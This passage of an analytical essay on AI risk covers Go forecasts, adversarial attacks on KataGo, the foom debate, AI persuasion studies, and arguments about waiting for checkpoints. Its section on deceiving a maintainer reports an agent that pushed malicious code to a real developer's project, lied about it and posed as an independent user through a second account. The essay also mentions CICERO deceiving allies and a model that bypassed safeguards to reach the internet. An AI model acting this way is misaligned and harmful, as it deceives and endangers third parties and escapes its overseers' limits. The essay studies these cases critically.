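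Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written the day before the match with Lee began, disputes the impression that everyone was surprised. He found no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go, and some people had made much better forecasts. Several of the forecasts he discusses appear below, along with Levy's and one from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*:

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast |
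|---|---|---|
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | Superhuman play in about 2015 |
| Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone | 2014 | Beating professionals without a head start in perhaps ten years |
| Nick Bostrom | 2014 | Beating the world champion in about a decade, if the trend continued |
| Michael Bowling, an expert on game-playing AI | 2015 | Superhuman play within five years at most |
| David Levy | Before 2016 | World champion level in about 2035 |

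Yamashita extrapolated a trend in the strength of Go programs and was only a year off. Brundage takes this as evidence that extrapolation beats intuition, but Bostrom also relied on a trend, and his forecast was about eight years too late. Extrapolating well depends on choosing the right trend and knowing what level it has to reach. Go at least had a ranking system that put people and programs on the same scale, and forecasters of AGI have no equivalent.

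The forecasters also had to guess how much effort anyone would put into Go. Earlier Go programs came from individuals or very small teams, while DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo. Its largest version used 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs. According to Brundage, AlphaGo with a single GPU would have been only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs, and perhaps no stronger than the newest of them. Levy admitted he had not allowed for Hassabis deciding to work on Go. A forecast of AGI can go wrong in the same way if a company suddenly spends far more on the problem, although companies already spend so much on AI that another jump of that size would be harder to finance.

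Go is therefore a good counterexample to the idea that experts nearly always foresee an achievement, but like the stories about flight and atomic power, it cannot show that they usually miss one. Levy himself had correctly predicted that a chess program would first beat the world champion in 1997.

### A game with a perfect simulator

*AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) argues that Go is hard only by the standards of the simplest category of AI problems. Nothing in Go happens by chance, both players can see the whole board, and the rules never change. A computer can simulate the game with little compute and score the result automatically. According to the essay, Go is challenging only because it has a huge number of possible moves.

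A good simulator matters most, because it lets a program practise. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million practice games had lasted an hour, playing them one after another would have taken about 560 years. Silver and colleagues list perfect knowledge of the rules among the things they gave the program, and its search needs that knowledge to work out exactly what the board will look like after each move. A general planning a war or a manager running a company has no such simulator. People react in ways that no rulebook describes, and a mistake can be damaging or impossible to undo.

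DeepMind later built MuZero, which learned to play Go without being given the game's rules to use in its search. But it still practised on the real game and received a correct result every time, so it did not remove the need for practice that is quick and easy to repeat.

Brundage distinguishes general methods from general systems. The same kind of learning can produce a champion Go player, a champion chess player and a program that plays video games, but each is still narrow. He thinks progress on general methods for building narrow systems doesn't imply much progress on building general ones. Since he wrote that in 2016, language models have become much broader than any game-playing program, which is evidence about AGI that a Go program could not provide.

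Some real tasks resemble Go. A computer can check a formal proof, and DeepMind used methods from AlphaGo's successors in AlphaProof, which helped reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hacking partly resembles Go too, because an attacker can practise on a copy of the target's software and quickly find out whether an attack works. Laboratory biology is much less like Go, since an experiment can take days and fail for reasons that nobody can see. Even Hassabis, who thinks AlphaGo's methods will help produce AGI, writes that real invention would mean inventing a game as deep as Go, not just a new strategy for playing it.

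### Beating a superhuman program

KataGo, a free Go program, is far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs to do nothing except beat it. They trained each attacker as follows:

1. Start with a random network and make it play a fixed copy of KataGo.
2. Train the network only on its own moves, so that it learns to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.
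3. When the attacker looks ahead, use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run this network on any position, but they did not let the attacker use its internal workings.
4. Begin with early, weak versions of KataGo and switch to stronger ones as the attacker improves.

The researchers' first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while a few of the attacker's stones still stood in KataGo's territory. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, that territory didn't count. Because this could be called a technicality, the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early and repeated the attack.

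The second attacker found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring when KataGo failed to protect it in time. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running with enough search to be superhuman, and 95.7% against the version that could not pass early. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the attacker won 72% of the time.

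Amateurs can beat the attacker, even though it beats a program that can beat professionals. It also won against other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could learn the trick, and one of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, used it to beat superhuman programs without help from a computer.

KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), and trained new attackers that could beat each one.

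The extra examples stopped the original attacker completely, but a variant of it won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. Another variant beat the May 2024 version 56% of the time, even though KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The researchers also found a different kind of attack in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. This attack won 91% of games against the December version but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

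Researchers next trained KataGo against an attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat the earlier attackers nearly every time when it searched enough. But a new attacker that had never played against the intermediate versions still won 81% of games against it at a modest level of search. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended KataGo.

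Finally, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's neural network design with a vision transformer, a different design also used for images. Ring attacks beat this program as well, so KataGo's design was not the cause of the weakness. They suspect that programs trained only by playing against themselves can develop persistent weaknesses that an identical opponent never exploits.

A person can explain to a novice how to defend against the ring attack, and its variants look much the same to human players. KataGo could be trained on thousands of examples and still fail when the shape changed slightly. It must therefore evaluate these groups very differently from a person, even though its evaluations are better in almost every normal game.

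### What the weakness means for risk

KataGo is an extreme case of jagged capability, and both sides of the argument can use it. A sceptic can say its strength was shallower than it looked. If a program can play better than any professional and still miss something an amateur would see, a good score on a test of hacking or planning may be a poor guide to how an AI would do against determined opponents. People fighting a hostile AI might also find a trick that defeats it, as Pelrine did against KataGo.

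That last hope depends on having time and access. The researchers had a fixed copy of KataGo that they could play as often as they liked, and losing a game did them no harm. People trying to stop a hostile system might have neither a copy of it nor time to practise. The professionals who lost 60 games to AlphaGo Master did not find a winning trick during those games, though Go programs of several kinds turned out to have the ring weakness. But an attack that works on one system may also work on others, so defenders could practise on a similar system before they met the hostile one.

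Brittleness also makes some harms more likely. If a company put an AI system in charge of a power grid because it performed better than human operators, an attacker might find the one situation in which it fails badly. An attacker might do the same to an AI system that monitors other AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Wang and colleagues conclude that making systems more capable is not enough to make them robust, and that developers will need to work on robustness directly. Later defences failed, which supports this conclusion at least for Go. Go should be an easy case because the attacker can only make legal moves.

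A brittle system can also do harm without winning every time. To remain unbeaten, KataGo has to withstand every strategy an opponent might use, but a hacking system that fails against nine companies and succeeds against the tenth has still done damage. Brittleness is more reassuring when an AI would have to overcome organised resistance for months, since its opponents could study its mistakes and try again.

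### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson

AlphaGo Zero also revived a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In 2008 they had argued about whether a single AI system could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, an event Yudkowsky called "foom". Hanson expected progress to come from many firms and many specialised parts, with knowledge accumulating gradually.

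Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that the program was evidence that AI can advance quickly with a simple design. AlphaGo Zero got better results by discarding all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. One laboratory had pulled far ahead without buying components from a large market of specialised firms. Go programs had also gone from losing to professionals to being far better than them in about two years, without needing a program that could redesign itself. Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is clearly not a general AI. But he argued that if progress has to be slow and depend on many specialised parts even for general AI, it should not look so fast and simple for a narrow one.

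Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, powerful tool of the kind computer scientists had been finding for decades, such as methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data that far outperform any person. He accepted that an AI-based economy could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could outgrow everyone else across as many tasks as the economy contains. Most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and he expected broad AI to do the same. In *How Different AGI Software*, his summary of another exchange with Yudkowsky about Go, he argues that big jumps in innovation are rare and that most of the value comes from many small improvements.

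Hanson was right that one success in a narrow field is little evidence of how many tools a general system would need. But he was too quick to treat AlphaGo Zero as just another tool. When a method replaces many hand-made parts with one network, that is some evidence that complexity is less necessary than it seemed, and the evidence is stronger if the same thing keeps happening in other fields. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, big innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence.

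Language models have since provided a better test. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of it could also apply to GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI. They used a simple, standard design and a lot of computing power, and they beat many specialised programs at their own tasks. That counts against Hanson's expectation that broad ability would require combining many separate tools, although today's AI agents rely on other software for searching, calculating and remembering.

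The evidence gives less support to the idea that one small project will pull far ahead of everyone else. Several companies now build models of similar ability, at enormous cost, and open-weight models follow within months. AlphaGo Zero showed that a program could improve very quickly at one task after its developers found the right method, but this is only part of what Yudkowsky needed to show.

### Which tasks allow the same kind of practice

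Go-playing programs show that a machine can get superhuman results without human-like thought. Levy's mistake was to think otherwise, and people repeat it when they say that AI will never be good at a task because the task needs intuition or because experts cannot explain how they do it. A better objection is that the machine has no way to practise the task millions of times and find out each time whether it succeeded. People can check this by looking at the task, without settling what intelligence is.

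Whether the lesson applies to serious harm therefore depends on how the harm would happen. Hacking allows far more quick practice than spreading a new disease or keeping a factory running. Persuasion is a less bounded test than Go because no simulator can perfectly reproduce a bank clerk deciding whether to believe a caller. A machine might still learn to persuade people without anything like human understanding, but victories at Go cannot show that it will.

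## Whether harm requires human social understanding

Most ways of gaining power involve other people. Somebody has to sign the contract, approve the payment, unlock the server room or decide not to switch the machine off. A sceptic can therefore accept that Go programs win without human-like thought and still doubt that an AI system would get far in the world. The argument goes like this:

1. To gain power or do serious harm, an AI system has to get people to do things.
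2. Getting people to do things takes human social understanding.
3. That understanding is evolved and largely tacit, so it is hard to build into a machine.

There are good reasons to think social understanding is hard to build. Humans evolved in groups where misjudging a rival could be fatal, and children spend years practising social skills with their families. Adults can usually tell when "fine" means "no", but hardly anyone could write down the rule. An AI might speed up medical research and still misread social conventions, since being good at chemistry wouldn't make it good at office politics. People who worry about AI sometimes picture a human mind with more speed and memory, and take its social skill for granted.

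The usual reply is that only the effect on people matters, and a machine may produce it by other means, just as Go programs win by different means than human players. A cuckoo chick gets a reed warbler to feed it without understanding anything about warblers. But the cuckoo's one trick works on only a few kinds of bird, and people are harder to fool for long. The reply shows that human-like understanding may be unnecessary, but only experiments can show whether machines can manage without it.

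The claim that an AI system needs people's cooperation is also doubtful for some harms. An attack on a computer network may not need anyone's cooperation, and a criminal who uses AI can persuade or deceive people himself. The objection is strongest for an AI system that acts against everyone's wishes and has to win people over without human help. Such a system would need social navigation, which means predicting, persuading, negotiating with and deceiving people to reach a goal.

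### Predicting what people believe and want

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and want. In a classic test, a child hears a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and someone moves it to a box without her seeing. The child then has to say where Sally will look for the marble. Language models can answer written versions correctly, but their answers have been inconsistent when researchers changed small details.

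Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, argue that even a correct answer is weak evidence of theory of mind, because a child can pass by applying the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" and only has to watch Sally, not interact with her. Their paper instead uses a game called MindGames, in which a persuader has to change another player's decision by choosing what to reveal.

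The other player, the target, picks one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models and the speed of their development, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four. Learning two particular facts of those four would lead the target to pick the persuader's proposal. Learning either of the other two would prevent that, so the persuader can't succeed by revealing everything.

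A persuader who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts every time. The part in brackets is the chance that both helpful facts come up among the remaining seven. The best number to reveal is six, which wins about 7.5% of games.

In the first experiment, the target was a bot that followed its assigned preferences strictly. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything. In the "revealed" version of the game, the persuader could see what the bot knew and wanted. In the "hidden" version, the persuader had to ask. Moore and colleagues compared people with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, and then repeated the game with people as targets. These are the shares of games that the persuaders won:

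| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 was much better than people at using information about the target's mind, but it did no better than chance when it had to get that information first. It asked fewer questions than people and revealed about twice as many facts. An earlier study with the same game, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), found the same weakness in an older OpenAI model.

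The weakness almost disappeared when the target was a person. In the hidden games with assigned preferences, o3 asked, on average, less than one question every two games and still won half of them. People often volunteer what they want, for example by asking which option is best for the environment. They also seem willing to go along with the persuader when doing so leaves them no worse off, whereas the bot kept its first choice whenever two options looked equally good.

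These wins were not all manipulation. With assigned preferences, people almost never chose worse than the bot would have with the same information, and in 19% of games they chose better. When people had their own preferences, persuaders could also change those preferences, and both o3 and the human persuaders won far more often than they would have by giving the bot the same facts.

The second and third experiments were small. Moore and colleagues excluded more than half of the games, mostly because the target's first choice didn't fit their preferences, and o3's 94% comes from only 18 games. Its leads in the hidden games could be due to chance. The result against the bot is more reliable, but its cause is uncertain. Moore and colleagues think o3 relies on associations between cues and behaviour and lacks a model of how beliefs cause behaviour. They accept that it might instead have been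 bad at planning over several steps, or confused by such an unhelpful partner. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may not have the same weakness.

The human persuaders' behaviour also weakens the sceptic's case. They put about six questions per hidden game to the bot but only 1.3 to people with their own preferences, so even people seem to do most of their persuading without carefully working out what the other person thinks.

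### Persuading debaters' and canvassers' audiences

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

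The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The researchers also selected 87 talented amateurs through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants, and hired fundraising canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

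| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems shifted people's opinions by about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders.

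Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their one-point improvement could have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited the length and speed of its replies. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When held to roughly their length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters, give or take 1.7 points, and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were true, and participants could hardly tell when a partner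 was giving them false information.

This looks like o3's approach in MindGames. The AI's advantage seems to come from giving people a lot of information quickly, which doesn't require special insight into the reader. But speed doesn't fully explain its ability, because a system that ties with coached debating champions at their own pace is already a very good persuader.

Human persuaders were no more persuasive when they said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. They reported doing so in 71% of the human conversations, and the AI's lead over those conversations was 6 points. The sceptic might expect people to do better with this approach, because warmth, stories and listening seem to be the most human parts of persuasion.

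In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. This shows that a machine can come across as empathetic, contrary to the objection that it will struggle to do so, though it doesn't show that the AI felt or understood anything.

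Most of the effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

The setting also favoured the AI. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to a stranger, typically for 14 minutes or less. The human persuaders had to type their replies and could not paste in prepared answers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators, politicians or friends of the participants might have done better, and that people may be more persuasive face to face. Outside an experiment, most people would not read 294-word replies from a stranger about a policy they hadn't asked about.

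How much it matters that persuasion fades depends on the harm. An attacker who wants an employee to hand over a password needs only a few minutes of trust. An AI system that relied on a country's ministers for continued control of power stations would need them to stay persuaded for years, while its opponents argued with them. Critch and Krueger imagined an AI with enough social skill to manipulate whole nations into giving up their resources. A small shift in opinion after one conversation is very weak evidence that such a system is close.

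### Negotiating

In a negotiation, the other side wants something too and may break its promises. The board game Diplomacy tests how well players handle this. Seven players each control a European power, bargain in private and then reveal their moves all at once. No agreement is binding, so players have to win allies and guess who will betray them.

Meta's program CICERO played 40 games of Diplomacy against people in an online league in 2022. It scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. CICERO's planning program used the board and the conversations to predict everyone's moves and chose good moves in response. Its language model, trained on messages from human games, then wrote messages that fitted the plan.

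CICERO therefore used predictions about other players to decide what to tell them, much as the hidden games in MindGames require. But Meta's researchers designed it for a single game with a fixed set of legal moves. Its wins are also limited evidence of social skill, because a player can win at Diplomacy through tactics. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games between CICERO and people for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They found that CICERO's strategy was excellent but that it still had difficulty with persuasion and deception.

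CICERO sometimes deceived people, although Meta had tried to make it honest. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, describe a game in which CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England and then promised to protect England. A program can evidently mislead an ally without anything like a human intent to betray, simply because its plan changes or its message doesn't match its plan.

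More recent studies use general language models. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another more than 180,000 times. Warm negotiators tended to do better, as they often do among people. But an AI that bargains well with other AIs may still do badly with humans.

In a 2025 test closer to ordinary business, Anthropic let one of its models run a small shop in its office. Employees talked the model into giving them discounts and free goods, and the shop lost money. The model was friendly and fluent but gave in too easily, which better training might fix. The models in these studies are old by current standards, so the evidence against the sceptic is weakest on negotiation.

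### Deceiving a maintainer

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, asked judges to chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and say which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of character, the judges identified it as the person 73% of the time. The judges knew that one partner was a machine, but they had only five minutes and nothing to lose if they were wrong.

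In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive people who didn't know they were involved in a test. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes the test, in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of the 43 that used its model.

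In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 mistakenly identified a real software developer's projects as a way into the simulated network. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent had found a connection between the developer's email address and records on its own test machine. It proposed a change containing malicious code to one of the developer's public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

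Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the problem and warned the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The agent edited its code to look harmless, said it had left the suspicious part in by accident after private testing, and kept pressing the maintainer to accept the change. Then a second account, which the agent had also created, joined the discussion, posing as an independent user who had reviewed the code and wanted it.

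Demir did not realise that he was arguing with an AI. He told Reuters that he began to doubt his own conclusion after reading the replies from both accounts. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked another AI model to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the change. AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused real-world harm.

The deception failed because Demir checked the code. The conversation alone had made a technically skilled person less sure of something he had got right. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. A less careful maintainer, or one Demir had not warned, might have accepted the change.

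The agent's tactics were old. Swindlers have long used accomplices who pose as satisfied customers, and people have used fake accounts to win arguments since the early internet. The agent could use these tactics while badly misunderstanding its situation. It targeted a maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. A human swindler this confused about whom to target would be ineffective, but he would still be a nuisance to the person he picked.

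One episode is not enough to estimate how often agents would behave like this or how often they would succeed. Mythos 5 may also have been unusual. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the episode from a particular point, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often treated real targets as simulated, but it continued even after being told repeatedly that they were real people. In a follow-up investigation, AISI (2026) concluded that alignment failures had contributed, meaning that the model did not reliably act as people intended or respect the limits they set.

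These findings are about what the model was inclined to do, not how skilled it was. A model that never tries to deceive anyone unprompted could still do it well if a criminal told it to.

An agent that rarely succeeds can keep trying. If one attempt in 50 worked, 100 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of at least one success. Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, since a maintainer who spots a trick can warn others, and websites can close fake accounts. These defenses work best if the attacker needs to deceive many people in the same way.

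### Where a machine gets its social skill

The objection relies on social skill being tacit, but people use that skill whenever they write, and they have left an enormous written record of flattery, bargaining, apologies and lies. A language model trained on that record can learn patterns that nobody has put into rules, as AlphaGo did from the moves of expert players. A machine that learns this way doesn't have to repeat the long evolution that produced human social skill.

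Training on human writing limits what a model can learn. Text leaves out tone of voice, facial expressions and much of what colleagues know about each other after ten years in the same office. People also write down arguments more readily than the quiet favours and threats that make an organisation work. The model might therefore be excellent at a short written exchange but poor at running a political party.

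Practice could take a model beyond its human examples, but social practice is slower than practice at Go. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, about 260 times the number of conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues analysed over seven months. But the researchers scored each conversation by measuring how far the person's opinion had moved. AISI doesn't allow them to share most of the transcripts, partly because someone could use scored conversations to train more persuasive models. Companies whose chatbots talk to hundreds of millions of people a week could collect far more feedback, although a score taken after ten minutes would teach a model little about keeping someone's trust for years.

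### Human-like or merely effective

For short written conversations, the evidence favours the view that AI systems can influence people effectively without human-like social understanding. The systems persuaded people mainly by giving them more information, and o3 failed when it had to find out what an unhelpful partner wanted. The agent that deceived Demir for a while had misunderstood who he and the maintainer were. I am less confident about the newest models, because the best test of theory of mind used a model from April 2025, and a confused agent could still know quite well how people react to social pressure.

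The opposite answer, "human-like after all", also has something in its favour. The models learned from people, their tactics are familiar, and human persuaders also rely more on stock arguments than on carefully studying the person they are talking to.

The objection gains little whether or not the models have human social understanding. If they lack it, their results show that a machine can persuade and deceive people without it. If they have it, it was not too hard for a machine to acquire. A sceptic could reasonably reply that the models have only a shallow part of it and that serious power needs the rest, but the sceptic then has to name the tasks that need deep understanding.

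Sustained influence over institutions is the best candidate for a harm that requires human social understanding. None of these experiments tested whether an AI could hold a coalition together, survive an investigation or keep officials loyal after they had reason to be suspicious. Institutions can also make their staff behave more like the bot in MindGames than like a talkative volunteer. A bank clerk who must ring a customer back on a known number before moving money doesn't have to win an argument with the caller. Such rules also work against human swindlers, but they fail when staff skip them because the caller seems nice.

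The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that an AI could soon gain lasting control of a country through persuasion. It is much less reassuring to a software maintainer deciding whether to accept a stranger's code, because the stranger only has to be convincing once.

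## Deciding what to do before the path is clear

The last premise of the missing-path argument is that uninformed forecasts do not warrant concern now. Most people who accept it want to wait until somebody can see a path to dangerous AI and start work then. Some protections are available today. A software maintainer can guard against deceptive strangers by checking every change before accepting it, whether AGI is five years away or fifty. Other protections take years to build, so it matters when people start on them.

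Waiting until the path to AGI is clear works if protections can still be ready before the danger arrives. The time they take to get ready is their lead time. If a law takes three years to draft, pass and enforce, and dangerous AI arrives two years after the path becomes clear, people who waited to start on the law will be a year late.

It is not unusual for a law to take three years. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* notes that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but California did not pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025. Frightened governments can move much faster, as they did when they ordered lockdowns in 2020, but emergency measures tend to be crude.

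### What starting now is worth

A rough sum shows how much an early start might achieve. Suppose that:

- There is a 5% chance that dangerous AI will arrive so soon after the path becomes visible that work begun at that point won't be ready.
- If that happens, there is a 15% chance that work begun today will transfer to the AI in question.
- If the work does transfer, it lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, say from 30% to 20%.

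Multiplying 0.05 by 0.15 by 0.10 gives 0.00075, so the expected gain from starting now is 0.075% of whatever the disaster would destroy. This calculation includes no benefit from early work in the other 95% of cases, where the danger never comes or people who waited can still act in time.

If the disaster were a cyberattack that cost $1 trillion, the expected gain would be worth $750 million. That would justify spending $100 million on a research programme with these odds, but not $1 billion. If the disaster killed all eight billion people alive, the expected gain would be six million lives, which should still be compared with what else the money could do. If a charity could save 200,000 lives by spending $1 billion on malaria prevention, a $1 billion AI programme with the same odds as above would be expected to save 30 times as many.

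All three inputs are guesses, and people who disagree about AI risk would change them:

| | Sceptic | Illustration | Worrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the interval is too short | 0.5% | 5% | 20% |
| Chance that today's work transfers | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| Cut in the chance of disaster | 1 point | 10 points | 20 points |
| Expected gain, as a share of the loss | 0.00025% | 0.075% | 2% |
| Expected lives saved if everyone would die | 20,000 | 6 million | 160 million |

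With the sceptic's numbers, the malaria charity does ten times as much good as the AI programme. The worrier's gain is 8,000 times the sceptic's, though no input differs by more than a factor of 40.

Littman mainly disputed the chance of transfer, because he thought nobody could do useful work yet. If that chance is zero, early work gains nothing, however likely the disaster. Someone who expects plenty of warning would give a lower estimate of the chance that the interval is too short, while Yudkowsky, who expected no fire alarm, would give a higher one.

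The inputs also depend on one another. The interval is most likely to be short if AGI needs only more scaling and a few extensions of present systems, and then safety work on present systems is more likely to transfer. If the chance of transfer is 40% when the interval is short, the gain rises from 0.075% to 0.2%. But a new method that one laboratory developed in secret could also arrive suddenly, and today's safety work might not transfer to it.

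The sum leaves out the harm that early work can do. Research meant to make AI systems obey instructions also makes them more useful, so companies may build them faster. If early work were as likely to raise the chance of disaster as to lower it, starting now would have no expected gain.

### Checkpoints

The case for waiting is stronger if people can describe the warning signs in advance. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried to do this in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in 2023. They identified three ways one species has driven another to extinction: competing for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, and changing its environment. They argue that none of these fits AI at present, because people supply AI systems with energy, chips and buildings.

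An AI could do without people only if the economy were fully automated, including mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories. Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time because robotics is progressing much more slowly than software. At each major step, people could notice the danger and intervene. Until automation was complete, a superintelligence would have a reason to keep people alive, much as people have a reason to keep the plants that produce their oxygen. An AI could also kill large numbers of people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build autonomous weapons, and others could try to stop them from doing so.

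This is a better argument than the claim that nobody knows how AGI would work, because it is based on things people can look for. For example, anyone can check that no country has an automated supply chain for chips. If Richards and colleagues are right, 5% is much too high an estimate of the chance of too little warning, at least for extinction.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from this essay and from similar remarks by other critics:

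1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after people had passed several distinct checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include deciding whether to build it, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to let it have weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

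The conclusion is that people can prevent the disaster by making the right decisions. Swoboda and colleagues reject the checkpoints that come after somebody has built a superintelligence, because such a system could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into military networks and copy itself to many places. They find the decision whether to build it more promising, but they doubt that people would recognise a dangerous system in time or agree not to build it. AI models have surprised their developers with new abilities, and companies have commercial reasons to play down the risks. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined. Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at that institute.

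Their case against the later checkpoints relies heavily on defining superintelligence as being better than people at nearly everything, from which they infer that it would find a way past them. But skill at hacking is not enough to build a chip factory, and building factories in secret would be hard for anyone. Richards and colleagues are probably right that an AI trying to live without people would be conspicuous for years. The need for an automated economy gives much less protection against a system that doesn't plan to survive, or against a person who uses AI to design a disease.

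The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that people who have an opportunity to act will take it. Most governments could have banned leaded petrol decades before they did. The record of AI companies is mixed. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them bypassed safeguards and got onto the internet without permission, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The pause suggests that Swoboda and colleagues were too pessimistic about whether companies would ever stop, although OpenAI did so only after its controls had failed.

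For checkpoints to be useful, somebody also has to measure how close AI systems are to each one, decide beforehand what result would justify stopping, and have the authority to act on that result. Anyone who wants to wait for a checkpoint therefore has a reason to fund some of this work now.

### Starting when the time left equals the time needed

Another way to justify waiting is to estimate how long the work will take and start when that much time remains. A student whose essay is due in ten days and takes two to write can safely begin on the eighth day. With AI, nobody knows how long the work will take or how much time remains.

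Suppose dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive in 5, 15 or 30 years, and protective work is equally likely to take 2, 5 or 10 years. On average, there are about 17 years left and the work takes about six, so following the rule means waiting 11 years. If the two numbers are independent, there are nine equally likely combinations. People who wait 11 years are too late in five of them. In three of those five, the AI has already arrived before they start. In the other two, it arrives four years after they start, but the work takes five or ten years. People who start now are too late in only one combination, where the AI arrives in five years and the work takes ten.

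Anyone following the rule would keep checking the evidence during the 11 years, which helps if the evidence arrives gradually, as Katja Grace expects. But estimates of the time left can fall quickly. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord cites a chart in which Metaculus forecasters' average estimate of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within five years. Someone who planned to start when AGI was 20 years away would have found out very late that the 20-year mark had passed.

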